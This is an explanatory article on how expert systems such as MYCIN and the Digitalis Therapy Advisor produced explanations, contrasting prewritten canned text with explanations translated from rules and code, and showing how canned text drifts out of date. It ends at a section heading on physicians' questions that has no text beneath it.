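# Canned explanation text and explanations generated from a program's own knowledge

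## What canned explanation text is and how it becomes false

Canned text is an explanation that a person writes in advance and stores in a program, which later displays it unchanged. The term comes from research on expert systems, which are programs that give specialist advice, such as which antibiotic to prescribe, by applying encoded knowledge to the facts of a case. From the 1970s on, their builders also wanted them to explain their advice. A programmer could write the explanations as finished sentences, or the program could produce them from the rules and facts it ran on. Canned text can become false because someone may edit a rule without updating the sentence that describes it, and the program will still display the old sentence.

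### The parts of an expert system

A group at Stanford University built MYCIN, one of the best-known early expert systems, in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by members of the project, describes its two main parts. The knowledge base holds the facts and rules of the subject, mostly as conditional statements of the form "if there is evidence for A and B, conclude that there is evidence for C." The rule interpreter, which the chapter calls the inference engine, is the general program that decides which rules to try and in what order, and applies them. Because the medical knowledge is in the knowledge base, a physician can add a rule without anyone rewriting the interpreter.

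*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives a typical MYCIN rule: if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a laboratory staining test) and has the round shape called coccus, then there is strong evidence (0.8 on a scale with a maximum of 1) that it is *Neisseria*. MYCIN mostly works backwards through such rules. To identify an organism, the interpreter finds the rules that conclude something about identity and checks their conditions. Any condition it cannot yet settle becomes a new goal with its own rules, until the interpreter reaches something it has to ask the physician. The order in which it tries rules and conditions therefore determines which questions the physician sees.

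As it works on a case, the program keeps an execution trace, a record of the steps it took. MYCIN's trace is a tree of goals. Each entry holds the question the program asked or the rules it tried, and why any rule failed.

### Why the builders wanted explanations

The MYCIN team's first grant application, in October 1973, listed explanation as a component of the system, alongside the consultation program and a way for experts to teach the system new rules. Scott and colleagues gave the reason that both experts and non-experts would more readily accept a program that could explain its actions.

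Swartout (1983) argued in *XPLAIN* that a physician who doubts an expert system's advice needs to see its method and the reasons behind it, partly to notice when a case falls outside what the rules cover. Expert systems have a narrow scope and rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that work for most patients but can fail for an unusual one. Swartout also noted that when doctors consult each other, they ask whether the consultant considered some factor or what difference a finding made, and they expect an answer grounded in medicine. He thought most physicians would reject a program that only took in data and printed a result.

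Some survey evidence supports this. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe collected questionnaires from 146 physicians, who rated 15 possible demands on a computer consultant from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions rated highest, with a mean of 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis averaged −0.45, and never making an error in treatment planning averaged −0.25.

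The survey recorded stated wishes, and its sample was friendly to medical computing. Of the 146 respondents, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on the subject. The other 61 were Stanford faculty and affiliated physicians who answered a mailing with a 41% response rate. The survey also did not establish whether the explanations these doctors wanted would be true. A physician reading a clear sentence on a terminal in 1980 could not tell from the sentence alone whether the program had assembled it from its rules or a programmer had typed it in two years earlier.

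### What a user may be asking

Someone who asks a program to explain itself can be asking at least three things: what it does in general, what it did in this case, and why that is reasonable. Swartout used the word "justification" only for answers to the third question, which explain the program's behavior in terms of the subject area.

Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* discusses a MYCIN rule that a patient under 8 should not get the antibiotic tetracycline. Printing the rule tells the user what the program does. For a five-year-old, the execution trace would add that the program applied the rule and rejected the drug. But the rule doesn't include the reason for it, which is that tetracycline settles in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN can give correct advice without that reason, much as a cook, in Swartout's comparison, can follow a recipe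 without knowing what the baking powder is for.

### Three ways to produce the words

Canned text is the simplest way to build explanations into a program. The programmer anticipates the user's questions, writes an answer to each, and attaches the answers to parts of the program as text strings. When the user asks what is going on, the computer displays the string for the part it has reached. Error messages are the most familiar example.

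A template is a prewritten phrase with blanks that the program fills from its rules or data. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* lists the phrases MYCIN stores for its medical terms. The phrase for an organism's identity is "the identity of" followed by an asterisk, which the program replaces with the organism under discussion.

Code translation turns the program's own rules or steps into English. If a rule tests for an age below 8, the translator reads the 8 from the rule and prints it. If someone changes the 8 to a 9, the next explanation will contain the 9. In practice, code translation is hard to separate from templates, because the translator also needs prewritten words. MYCIN translates a rule into English using many small templates, one for each building block of the rule language. A person wrote every phrase, but the rule determines which phrases are used and how they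 are arranged.

### How a true message turns false

Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, gave a sample of canned text. A program designed for adults might print it if someone tried to use the program on an infant:

THE PATIENT IS TOO YOUNG TO BE TREATED BY THIS PROGRAM.

He gave only the message. The code that follows, and everything that happens to it, is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the programmer puts the message under an age test:

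```
if age < 18 then
    print "THE PATIENT IS TOO YOUNG TO BE TREATED BY THIS PROGRAM."
    stop
```

The sentence is true when the programmer writes it, and because it says so little, it can stay true when the program changes. If someone lowered the age limit from 18 to 16, every patient who triggered the message would still be too young. But that edit would make a more helpful sentence false, such as "this program treats patients aged 18 and over". The more a canned sentence tells the user, the more edits can make it false.

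(The published record of the tetracycline rule has a small wobble of exactly this kind. Clancey's chapter gives the cut-off as 8 years, while Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System*, a look back at the same work, gives it as 7. Perhaps somebody changed the rule in between, or perhaps one of the numbers is a slip. The prose can't settle it; a printout of the rule at each date would.)

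Suppose a maintainer now edits the test itself, replacing `age < 18` with `weight < 45`, in kilograms, because safe doses in this program depend more on body weight than on age. Most patients that light are children, so the message still looks right and the maintainer leaves it unchanged. When a physician later enters a 70-year-old woman who weighs 43 kilograms, the program reports that she is too young.

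The message can also become false if somebody adds a condition to the original code. The program has no rules for pregnancy and should refuse pregnant patients. The code already has a line that prints a refusal and stops, so the quickest fix is to extend its condition to `if age < 18 or pregnant`. A pregnant 34-year-old then gets the message about being too young. This error is harder to catch than the one about weight because the message is still true for every child, so a tester who tries the program on a ten-year-old finds nothing wrong.

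Something similar happened in MYCIN's actual knowledge base. Clancey found that the meaning of "significance", a term the rules applied to organisms, had broadened as people writing rules attached new associations to it. It had come to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in the sample. This did not make the advice worse, since correct performance needed only the right links between data and conclusions, but it made the rules harder to understand and modify. Clancey at first called for a more principled way of writing rules to avoid the problem, but by 1993 he thought this broadening was inherent in how representations change.

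Finally, a message can become false even when nobody changes the test or the text. Suppose a team extends the original program to children. Children's doses depend on body weight, so the team adds a step before the age test that sends any patient under 18 with a recorded weight to a children's dosing table. Adults still pass the age test, so the only patients who now get the message are children with no recorded weight. The program rejects these children as too young, although it would accept them as soon as a nurse entered their weights. A reviewer who compares the test with its message will see no problem because the two still match, but whether the message is true depends on the whole program.

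Canned text can easily become false in a rule-based program, because much of the program's behavior depends on the order of its rules and their conditions. MYCIN's rule about alcoholism and meningitis checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks for alcoholism, so the rule never leads the program to ask about a child's drinking. A canned note beside the drinking question might read, "This question applies to adults only." If someone swapped the two conditions, the rule would still reach the same conclusions, but the note would be false. The order of whole rules also mattered. Clancey reports that the interpreter tried the rules for a goal in the order people had entered them, and that this was often the real reason MYCIN asked one question before another.

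All of these cases are examples of drift, a growing mismatch between an explanation and the program it describes that occurs when people change one without the other. Swartout lists drift first among his objections to canned text.

### Stale, incomplete, or accurate about a bad rule

A stale explanation was once true but no longer is. The message shown to the pregnant 34-year-old woman is stale, and comparing it with the earlier version of the code shows when it became false.

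An incomplete explanation contains nothing false but leaves out something the user needs. When the same line of code handles a pregnant patient of 16, the message is true, because she is under 18, but it doesn't mention her pregnancy. Her doctor might reasonably look for a version of the program for adolescents, which may have no rules for pregnancy either. The edit that made the message stale for one patient also made it incomplete for this one. A message can also be incomplete from the day it is written, as Swartout's was, because it never gave a reason for excluding children.

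An explanation can also describe the program correctly when the program is wrong. Suppose the programmer meant 18 but typed 81. For a man of 60, code translation would then produce something like "I do not treat this patient because the age is below 81." This accurately reports what the program did, so the explanation has high fidelity, which is the degree to which an explanation matches the knowledge and reasoning the program used (machine-learning papers call it faithfulness). The error is in the rule, and rewording the explanation would only hide it.

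This mistake is easy to spot because the sentence includes the absurd number. If the limit were 18 when it should medically be 16, most readers would miss the error, because the explanation gives no reason for the limit. Whether a rule is right can also depend on the patient. Clancey's example is a child with an infection that might be fatal. A physician who knows that the tetracycline rule protects teeth may decide to break it, and an accurate printout of the rule doesn't help with that decision.

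### The fidelity argument

Moore and Paris (1991) argue in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* that people can trust an explanation only if it accurately reflects the program's knowledge and reasoning. They conclude that the program must produce its explanations directly from the knowledge it uses to solve problems, because nobody can ensure that prewritten text or templates will stay accurate as the program evolves.

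## MYCIN: rules turned into English through templates

MYCIN only partly meets Moore and Paris's standard. As they require, it generated its explanations from the rules it reasoned with, but it used templates, which they distrust. How much could go wrong depended on what the templates described. *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) explains the choice that MYCIN's builders faced and why they chose as they did.

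### Describing every rule, or describing the parts

To explain a rule, a program needs a description of what the rule means. MYCIN's builders could have stored a description with each rule, or they could describe each building block of the small language in which the rules were written and have the program derive a rule's meaning from its blocks. Scott and colleagues called the second approach "reading" the rules. In 1977 MYCIN had about 400 rules, all built from 60 of these blocks, called primitives. Each primitive is a small function that does one job, such as testing whether a property has a certain value or recording a conclusion.

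The builders chose to describe the primitives rather than each rule because that left less to write and store. A new rule needed no description of its own as long as its author used the standard primitives. This seems to have saved work, since by 1979 Clancey, in *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*, put the number of rules at about 450, and the 1984 reprint of the paper by Scott and colleagues still gave the number of primitives as 60.

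This argument is about labor and doesn't mention explanations going out of date, although the same design helps with that too, since there is no separate description of the rule to forget to update. The concern for truth appears in *Explanation* (1980), a draft book chapter on TEIRESIAS, Randall Davis's program for explaining and editing MYCIN's rules. The builders put accuracy first, then comprehensibility, then convenience, and followed that order when the criteria conflicted. The chapter acknowledges a temptation to "dress things up just a bit" where MYCIN's behavior was unimpressive. But experts would use the explanations to find faults in the rules, and a flattering explanation would have hidden those faults.

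### Rule 009, word by word

The *Neisseria* rule described earlier is MYCIN's Rule 009. Its condition, in the programming language LISP, is

```
($AND (SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)
      (SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS))
```

and its action is

```
(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)
```

Inside each pair of parentheses, the function comes first, followed by its arguments, the items it works on. Rule 009 uses three primitives: `$AND`, `SAME` and `CONCLUDE`. `CNTXT` stands for the object the interpreter applies the rule to, here an organism. `GRAM`, `MORPH` (morphology, or shape) and `IDENTITY` are parameters, the MYCIN team's word for properties whose values the program tries to find. `TALLY` holds the certainty of the condition in the current case. The 800 is the certainty of the conclusion, in thousandths, if the condition definitely holds.

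Comparing the code with MYCIN's printed translation shows where the English words come from:

| In the rule | Where the English comes from | What MYCIN prints |
|---|---|---|
| `GRAM` | a phrase stored for the parameter | the gram stain of |
| `CNTXT` | the kind of object | the organism |
| `SAME` | the primitive's template | is |
| `GRAMNEG` | the value itself, unchanged | gramneg |
| `CONCLUDE` | the primitive's template | there is … evidence that … is |
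| `800` | the number, and a phrase for its size | strongly suggestive, (.8) |

The template for `SAME` therefore contributes very little. Most of the first condition comes from the parameter's phrase, and "gramneg" is the program's internal name for the value, not an English word. *Introduction* (1979), the opening chapter of the same book draft, acknowledges that all the replies from TEIRESIAS were either pre-formed or produced by simple template filling, and points to phrases like "a area" as evidence.

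MYCIN prints a rule's certainty number as a decimal and also uses it to select the adjective. In the project's published rules, .1 and .2 come out as "weakly suggestive" evidence, .5 and .6 as "suggestive", and .8 and .9 as "strongly suggestive". At 1.0 the program prints "it is definite". Whoever wrote the translator chose these phrases and the cutoffs between them, while the expert who supplied a rule chose its number.

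Each primitive also has a second template, which contains no English. For `CONCLUDE`, it lists the function's arguments in order: an object, a parameter, a value, the tally and the certainty factor. This argument template lets the program identify the parts of a rule. When asked how it decides that an organism is *Neisseria*, MYCIN fetches the rules that conclude something about identity and keeps those with `NEISSERIA` in the value position. When a physician types WHY in reply to a question, MYCIN prints the rule it is working on, separating the conditions it has already established from those still open. Typing HOW displays the rules that established a fact, or the number of the question the physician answered to supply it, and nobody has to write these replies in advance for each question and patient.

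### Changing a number or adding a rule

The following edits are hypothetical but use MYCIN's published design. In the first, an expert becomes less confident in Rule 009 and changes the 800 to 500. The next time MYCIN prints the rule, both the wording and the number for the evidence will change, from "strongly suggestive (.8)" to "suggestive (.5)".

If a physician adds a rule that uses `SAME`, `CONCLUDE` and parameters already in the system, MYCIN can print it in English at once. The new rule also turns up in answers to general questions, because the program finds those answers by searching the rules. Davis's program also read the rules to build rule models, which are summaries of what a group of rules has in common. When asked how it recognized *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, MYCIN answered that the relevant rules mostly used the site of the culture, the gram stain and the morphology, and that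 the last two tended to appear together. If people added enough rules that relied on something else, a newly built summary would include it.

A rule that needs a new part also needs new prewritten text. A new parameter needs an English phrase, and a new primitive needs both of its templates. Whoever writes this text can make mistakes. A misleading phrase for one parameter would put the same error into the translation of every rule that mentions it, but correcting the phrase once would fix them all. If the 400 rules had separate descriptions, each description containing the error would have to be corrected separately.

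### Changing what a primitive does

Editing a primitive is more dangerous because it can change what a rule does without changing the rule's English translation. Suppose that `SAME` accepts a value when MYCIN's certainty in it is above 0.2, and a programmer raises the threshold to 0.5. In one consultation that Scott and colleagues printed, klebsiella was one of eight candidates for an organism's identity, with a certainty of 0.4. A condition requiring that the organism be klebsiella would pass under the old threshold and fail under the new one, but its English translation would still be "the identity of the organism is klebsiella-pneumoniae".

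A physician reading "is" would probably not think of a threshold, so the translation was incomplete even before the edit. The edit changes which patients satisfy the rule, possibly for hundreds of rules at once, but all the translations stay the same.

This can happen because a template describes only how a function is called. Clancey's tutoring chapter, citing Davis's work, defines a function's template as a record of the order and general type of its arguments in a typical call. The program does not derive the template from the function's code. If a programmer swapped two arguments of `CONCLUDE` and forgot to update the template, MYCIN would look for an organism's name in the wrong position, and its answers would soon look odd. Changing the threshold inside `SAME` would cause no such visible error.

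The execution trace limits the damage somewhat, because after the edit it would correctly show that the rule failed on the klebsiella clause. A physician who then asked for the organism's identity would see klebsiella listed at .4 and might wonder why that wasn't enough, but the program couldn't explain it.

A rule's English can also leave out content that is stored in a list. Rule 058 applies if the culture came from one of "those sites that are normally nonsterile", and a separate list names the nine sites, including skin, nose and throat. If someone adds a tenth, the rule applies to more cultures while its English stays the same. A physician can ask MYCIN to print the current list of nonsterile sites, but MYCIN cannot print the code inside `SAME` in English.

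### Changing how the interpreter searches

The remaining edit is to the rule interpreter. Scott and colleagues chose to build the necessary knowledge of the interpreter into the explanation program, though they could have stored a description of it instead. They state that they did not try to make the program read the interpreter's code. Building in the knowledge was practical for one interpreter, but they remarked that it would not be feasible for a large number of rules.

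MYCIN answered questions with a set of routines called specialists, each of which handled one type of question. The programmer who wrote a specialist relied on knowing how the interpreter worked, for example that it kept a list of the rules that could determine each parameter, and that a value could come only from the user or from a rule. The specialist for "How do you know …?" had one answer template for each source. It used the trace to choose the template, then filled in the rule number, the value and the certainty.

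Much of such an answer would remain accurate after a change to the interpreter. TEIRESIAS relied on extra code in the interpreter to record every attempt to apply a rule, so as long as programmers kept that code working, the record would still show which rules the new interpreter had tried. However, the specialist's account of the record might no longer match how the new interpreter worked.

*Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, by Wallis and Shortliffe, describes a search method that would have caused this problem. To check one value of a parameter, MYCIN investigates all the possible values. If a rule depends on whether a patient's liver disease is alcoholic cirrhosis, a system like MYCIN investigates every liver disease it has rules for. Wallis and Shortliffe's experimental program tried only the rules that were relevant to alcoholic cirrhosis, which usually saved time.

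Suppose programmers had given MYCIN this narrower search without changing the specialists. A physician asks why it ruled out streptococcus. The specialist finds the rules that could have concluded streptococcus, prints that none of them succeeded, and offers to explain why each one failed. The published examples include several reasons for not using a rule: one of its conditions was already false, the program never needed the answer, it already had the answer for certain, or applying the rule would have led to circular reasoning. The new search adds another possible reason, that MYCIN was checking for a different organism and never considered streptococcus, but the specialist has no template for it. "None of these succeeded" would be literally true, but the physician would naturally take it to mean that MYCIN had evaluated the evidence for streptococcus and found it lacking.

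The meaning of a single rule's English translation can also depend on the interpreter. One condition of Rule 086 is that "the aerobicity of the organism is not known", where aerobicity is whether the organism can grow in the presence of oxygen. In his chapter on extending the rules, Clancey explains that MYCIN holds this rule back until it has tried all the ordinary rules about aerobicity, so "not known" means that none of them produced a conclusion. If a programmer removed this special treatment, "not known" would mean "not known yet", and the rule could apply before the ordinary rules had been tried. Its English translation would still be the same.

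The *Introduction* assumes that programmers have already established and debugged the interpreter. Davis's tools let a medical expert make extensive changes to the knowledge base, but none to the interpreter's basic method. The design is sensible on that assumption, because explanations of the parts that experts frequently edited changed with the edits, while the handwritten explanations described the interpreter, which was not supposed to change. But the program had no way to check whether the interpreter had changed.

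Even without a change to the interpreter, the explanations did not cover everything it did. According to *Explanation*, MYCIN generated its first eight or nine questions partly without its usual backward search through the rules, although they looked like all the others. A physician who asked about one of them could encounter operations that would take a long discussion to explain to a nonprogrammer. The system also did not mark rules whose authors had ordered the conditions to steer the search, according to the chapter. MYCIN would print such a rule correctly but would not indicate that the order was deliberate.

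Because MYCIN generated explanations by reading its rules, much less of their text had to be written in advance. Instead of more than 400 rule descriptions, people maintained templates for 60 primitives, a phrase for each parameter and the specialists' answers. Most edits to a rule could no longer make its translation false. Programmers made most of the edits that still could, and they might know where the templates were.

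### Notes that people wrote on the rules

Translating a rule into English could not supply a medical reason that the rule didn't contain, so the project used canned text for those reasons. Clancey credits Davis (1976) with first proposing that each rule include a justification, its author's name and the date of its last edit. Davis meant these as records for the people who maintained the knowledge base.

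Clancey took up the idea for GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. His example is Rule 578, which applies to a patient with bacterial meningitis who has serious burns and whose culture showed no organisms under the microscope. It concludes, with a certainty of .5, that *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* might be among the causes. The rule comes with a paragraph of justification, a reference to a 1971 article on bacteria in burned patients, the name of its author, Dr. Victor Yu, and the date it was last changed, September 8, 1976. According to the justification, a severe burn is sterile only very briefly. Gram-positive organisms then predominate, but gram-negative ones such as *Pseudomonas* dominate by the third day, and by the fifth they have invaded tissue well below the surface.

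Clancey calls such passages canned text, which doesn't update automatically when someone edits the rule. If an expert restricted Rule 578 to burns less than a day old, MYCIN's translation would include the new condition, but the paragraph beside it would still describe bacteria that take three days to become dominant, which would undermine the rule it is supposed to justify. The entry has only one date, so a reader couldn't tell whether anyone had reread the justification when the rule changed. The paragraph also doesn't explain the .5, or why the rule names only *Pseudomonas* when the paragraph lists *Klebsiella* and *Staphylococcus* too among the organisms most commonly found in burn patients.

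Oddly, Clancey wrote in a later chapter that MYCIN does not represent the justifications of its rules. Most likely, he didn't count a paragraph of English as representation, because MYCIN could display it but not reason with it. Removing every justification would not have changed any of MYCIN's advice. Even GUIDON didn't always use the paragraph. In a published dialogue, a student asks how the patient's burns are relevant, and the program replies that it will use them under Rule 578 to conclude that *Pseudomonas* might be present, which is a translation of part of the rule.

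Clancey tried to avoid writing a separate justification for each of 40 rules about bacterial meningitis. An infection usually follows the same course: an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, reproduces and causes symptoms. He wrote a program that restated the facts in a rule as steps in this process. For the rule linking alcoholism to *Diplococcus* meningitis, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the throat and mouth reach the lungs, and that it leaves the patient more susceptible to infection. This repeated the 1977 choice, but attached the description to the parts of a rule instead of the whole. The new weakness was that MYCIN did not use these causal steps to reach its conclusions, so testing its diagnoses would not have exposed a medical error in one of the steps.

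The team originally thought of a justification as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. By 1993 Clancey had come to think that it should record the reasoning behind a design, including what had been wrong with the previous version in use. Later changes to a rule are less likely to make this kind of note false. A hypothetical note such as "We added this condition in 1976 because the old rule missed burn patients" would still be true after someone removed the condition, though it would no longer explain the current rule.

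Wallis and Shortliffe used prewritten text more narrowly. Their program explained a conclusion by printing a chain of causes, and it chose how much detail to include based on ratings of the user's expertise and the complexity of each concept and rule. Where a rule linked two simple concepts by a complicated mechanism, the system's builder could attach a short written justification, which the program displayed if the rule was too complex for that user. They considered breaking the mechanism into further rules instead, but thought a builder would always have to stop somewhere, either because nobody knew the finer details or because the details wouldn't help.

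## The Digitalis Therapy Advisor and the case against canned text

Swartout developed his objections to canned text while working on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) program that advised physicians on doses of a heart drug. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, places it with MYCIN in the first generation of explanation systems. MYCIN searched a collection of separate rules, whereas the Advisor followed procedures, whose steps a programmer had put in a fixed order. Its explanations were mostly those steps translated into English.

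### The drug and the program

Digitalis is a group of drugs originally derived from foxglove. It strengthens the heartbeat and steadies some irregular rhythms, but it is easy to overdose. Swartout (1981), in *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs*, put the toxic dose at only about twice the dose that helps, compared with about twenty times for aspirin. He cited studies in which as many as 20% of hospital patients on digitalis showed signs of poisoning, and up to 30% of those patients died. One sign of poisoning is an irregular heart rhythm, and a doctor may mistake this for evidence that the drug isn't working yet and give more.

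Some patients are also unusually sensitive to the drug. Too much calcium in the blood, too little potassium, or damage to the heart muscle increases automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Digitalis increases automaticity too, so the combination can set off a life-threatening rhythm.

Pauker, Silverman and Gorry built the original program. In *A Digitalis Therapy Advisory* (1975), Silverman criticized existing dosing programs because they could not use all the clinical data, which included qualitative observations as well as measurements. The new program prompted the physician for information about the patient, lowered the dose in advance for any sensitivity it found, and printed a schedule. After the patient had taken the drug, the physician consulted the program again. It then assessed the helpful and toxic effects and revised its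 recommendations, as Gorry, Silverman and Pauker describe in *Capturing clinical expertise*.

### The explanation routines of 1977

Swartout revised the program and added explanations. He later called this version the "old Digitalis Advisor" to distinguish it from the one he built with XPLAIN. MYCIN's builders had chosen to translate rules partly to save labor, but Swartout worried from the start that text would stop matching the program, and he first raised the problem with manuals. In *A Digitalis Therapy Advisor with Explanations* (1977), he complained that programmers treat documentation as an afterthought and that it goes out of date unless they update it when they change the program. The user also may not have the manual at hand.

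His alternative was to produce most explanations from the code that calculated the dose. He wrote the program in OWL, an experimental MIT language whose expressions resembled English phrases. One step in the procedure for calcium, for example, was

```
(BECOME (FACTOR REDUCTION-HYPERCALCEMIA 0.75))
```

Hypercalcemia is a high level of calcium in the blood. The explanation routines printed this step as "I SET THE FACTOR OF REDUCTION DUE TO HYPERCALCEMIA TO 0.75."

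The routines could describe a procedure, show where the program used a variable, show where it set one, and list the circumstances in which it carried out a procedure. They could do each of these in general or for one patient's session, which made eight kinds of explanation. To explain a session, they read the execution trace, put the verbs into the past tense and added the patient's values.

A physician could also type "why?" when the program asked a question. The program replied by translating its current goals into English. In the published session, it then displayed canned text that gave medical background the code did not contain.

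Swartout used canned text for a second purpose. To judge whether a patient with heart failure was improving, the program added up points for signs such as lost weight, a method he thought would be foreign to physicians. A literal translation would have shown them only that the program had set the "measure of improvement" to some number, so he attached prewritten sentences, beginning "in other words", that described how much the patient had improved. He tied some of them to particular steps, so that a report on one patient would include only the sentences whose steps had run. This precaution was sensible but did not cover every edit, because if a programmer changed the number of points for a given weight loss, the sentence beside it would stay the same.

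So the old Advisor was a mixture, and its author knew the uses of canned text as well as its faults.

### Three objections

Swartout published three objections to canned text in his 1981 conference paper and repeated them, nearly word for word, in 1983. The first is that the code and the text can drift apart, because people can change one without changing the other. In 1981 he wrote that this makes it difficult to "guarantee" consistency between them, and in 1983 he changed "guarantee" to "maintain". The change matters because a careful team can maintain consistency without being able to guarantee it. A team that rereads every message after each edit to the program will catch most false ones, at least while the program is small, but it may still miss a case like the children's dosing table, where the edit was far from the message.

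Only this objection, of the three, is directly about truth, and it is also the one that maintenance can do the most to address. It is a weak reason to avoid canned text in a small program that rarely changes. It is a much stronger reason in an expert system, which people build expecting specialists to keep changing its knowledge base.

Swartout's second objection is that the programmer has to anticipate every question and write an answer to it, which he considered nearly impossible for a large system. Even if every stored sentence were true, a physician who asked an unexpected question would get no answer.

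The old Advisor checked for six sources of sensitivity: calcium, potassium, heart damage, low oxygen in the blood, thyroid function and advanced age. If each is either present or absent, the question "Which of these affected my patient's dose?" has 2⁶ = 64 possible answers, even if the answers leave out amounts. A programmer could write just six sentences and have the program display the ones that apply, but the program would have to consult its trace to choose them. It would also need a template to include the patient's own calcium level.

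Maintaining canned text doesn't help with a question nobody anticipated, because there is no answer to update. Collecting questions from users helps, but it never covers every question. Translating code into explanations has a milder form of the same problem. Swartout had to anticipate the eight kinds of question his routines could handle, but not the answers, and users could ask the same kinds of question about a new procedure as soon as somebody wrote it.

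The third objection is that a program displaying canned text has no conceptual model of what the text means. Swartout wrote that to the computer, "one text string looks much like any other". He concluded that such a program would have trouble drawing analogies or explaining the same thing at different levels of detail. Suppose a physician has just read why low potassium calls for a smaller dose and then asks about calcium. A good answer would be that high calcium has the same effect on the heart. The programmer could write "as with potassium" into the calcium message, but those words would puzzle a physician who asked about calcium first.

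This objection is mainly about the quality and range of explanations, and no amount of maintenance would answer it. It also bears on whether the explanations are true, though Swartout didn't spell this out. A program that cannot interpret its own messages cannot check them against its code, so people must do all the checking needed to meet the first objection.

But code translation does only a little better here. The old Advisor could explain itself more generally by describing a procedure higher up in the program. When asked how it checked sensitivities, it printed seven lines. The first six began "I CHECK SENSITIVITY DUE TO", and the last was "I COMPUTE THE FACTOR OF ALTERATION." Swartout called this explanation verbose and redundant. The explanation also left out what the program would do if it found a sensitivity and why these six conditions counted as sensitivities.

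### A calcium rule with new numbers

The published examples from the two versions of the Advisor allow a test of the first objection. The old version set the reduction factor for calcium to 0.75 if the patient's calcium level was above 10 or the patient was receiving calcium intravenously. Otherwise the factor was 1, which leaves the dose unchanged. In the examples from the version built with XPLAIN, the threshold is 11 and the factor is 0.8. In one of these examples, the patient has a calcium level of 13, and the program lowers the dose from 0.25 to 0.20.

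Here is a canned sentence that a programmer might have written for the old version. It is hypothetical, and neither program contained it:

IF SERUM CALCIUM IS ABOVE 10, I MULTIPLY THE DOSE BY 0.75.

If the sentence had stayed in the later version, it would have misdescribed the treatment of two groups of patients. The numbers below are for a starting dose of 0.25, with no intravenous calcium and no other sensitivity.

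| Calcium level | Dose according to the old sentence | Dose under the later figures |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10.5 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| 13 | 0.1875 | 0.20 |

The error at 13 is small, and the physician would still be right that the program had reduced the dose. The error at 10.5 is worse, because the physician would believe that the program had already allowed for the calcium when it had not, and the dose would be a third higher than the sentence implied.

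The comparison shows that the numbers in such a program can change within a few years, though Swartout doesn't explain why they differ, and it isn't evidence that anyone was misled. Translation handles such changes easily because it takes the numbers from the program itself. The later version's explanation included the program's threshold of 11 and factor of 0.8, along with the patient's own values.

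A template with two blanks would have worked as well, but the same paper mentions a change that such a template could not have handled. The old Advisor reduced the dose by a fixed percentage whenever the patient's potassium fell below a threshold, while the most recent version varied the reduction according to how low the potassium was. A template of the form "if potassium is below __, I reduce the dose by __ percent" cannot express a sliding scale, so somebody would have to notice the problem and rewrite the template.

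(Swartout saw a possible use for the outdated explanation. Teachers often begin with a simplified account that is strictly false, and he suggested that a program could keep its old threshold rule for that purpose, then describe how the current rule differs. The important condition is that the program would have to keep a record of which version was which.)

### What translation costs

Swartout wrote that because translated explanations reflect the code directly, consistency between the two "is assured". This is true of numbers and steps but too strong a claim about names. When one procedure in the old Advisor used another, the explanation routine printed only the second procedure's name. Swartout designed it this way because he assumed that each name would fairly summarize what the procedure did. If a programmer added a test of kidney function to the procedure for advanced age, the overview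 would still read "I CHECK SENSITIVITY DUE TO ADVANCED AGE", which would be incomplete. A physician could at least ask for a description of that procedure and find the new test in it. This is an improvement on MYCIN, which could not print the code behind a word like "is".

Relying on names also made work for the programmer. A program runs just as well with variable names like G00001, but a translator would copy them into its English explanations. In an approach he called Semantic Model Programming, Swartout tried to give every procedure and variable a name that a physician would recognize, and to make each procedure correspond to one step in an expert's thinking. He later acknowledged that it may be difficult or even impossible to structure a program so that its users can easily follow it.

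His own example of a failure is an explanation of how the old Advisor dealt with a patient who had myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid. After reporting that the user had confirmed the disease, the trace listed four actions:

1. The program added myxedema to the "present and correctable conditions".
2. It removed myxedema from the "degradable conditions", leaving four others, which it named.
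3. It set the factor of reduction due to myxedema to 0.67.
4. It added myxedema to the "reasons of reduction".

Only the third action affects the dose, which it cuts by about a third. The other three are bookkeeping that the program needed to keep track of which conditions the patient had and why it had reduced the dose, something a physician would do without thinking. Swartout called these steps "somewhat mystifying" and thought they were more likely to confuse physicians than to enlighten them. The reader also has to infer from the words "factor of reduction" that the program is going to lower the dose.

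The trace accurately records what the program did, but a person writing canned text for the same procedure would probably have produced something shorter and much more useful, such as "Because the patient has myxedema, I reduced the dose by a third". That sentence would become false as soon as somebody changed the 0.67. A translator working only from the code could not have produced it, because nothing in the code marks the third step as medicine and the others as record-keeping. A reader also could not have learned from the trace that the rule was medically mistaken, which Swartout discovered when he rebuilt the program.

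His main objection to translation was that it could not supply reasons. When a physician typed "why?" after the old Advisor asked for the calcium level, it replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. This reply places the question within the procedure but doesn't explain what calcium has to do with digitalis. The connection is that both increase automaticity. The person who wrote the calcium procedure knew this, but the program could run without it, just as MYCIN could apply its tetracycline rule without the reason behind it.

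A 1984 reprint of Swartout's conference paper slightly softens its criticism of the old routines. The original said that this kind of explanation "can't state why the system did what it did", while the reprint said it had "only a limited ability" to do so, citing the calcium reply. The change seems fair, since a chain of goals is one kind of answer to "why?", though it isn't a medical justification.

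Canned text could fill this gap, and Swartout had used it to do so in 1977. It carries the same risk as the notes on MYCIN's rules. After somebody changes a rule, a stored reason such as "high calcium makes dangerous heart rhythms more likely" can still be true but no longer explain the rule.

### The questions physicians asked

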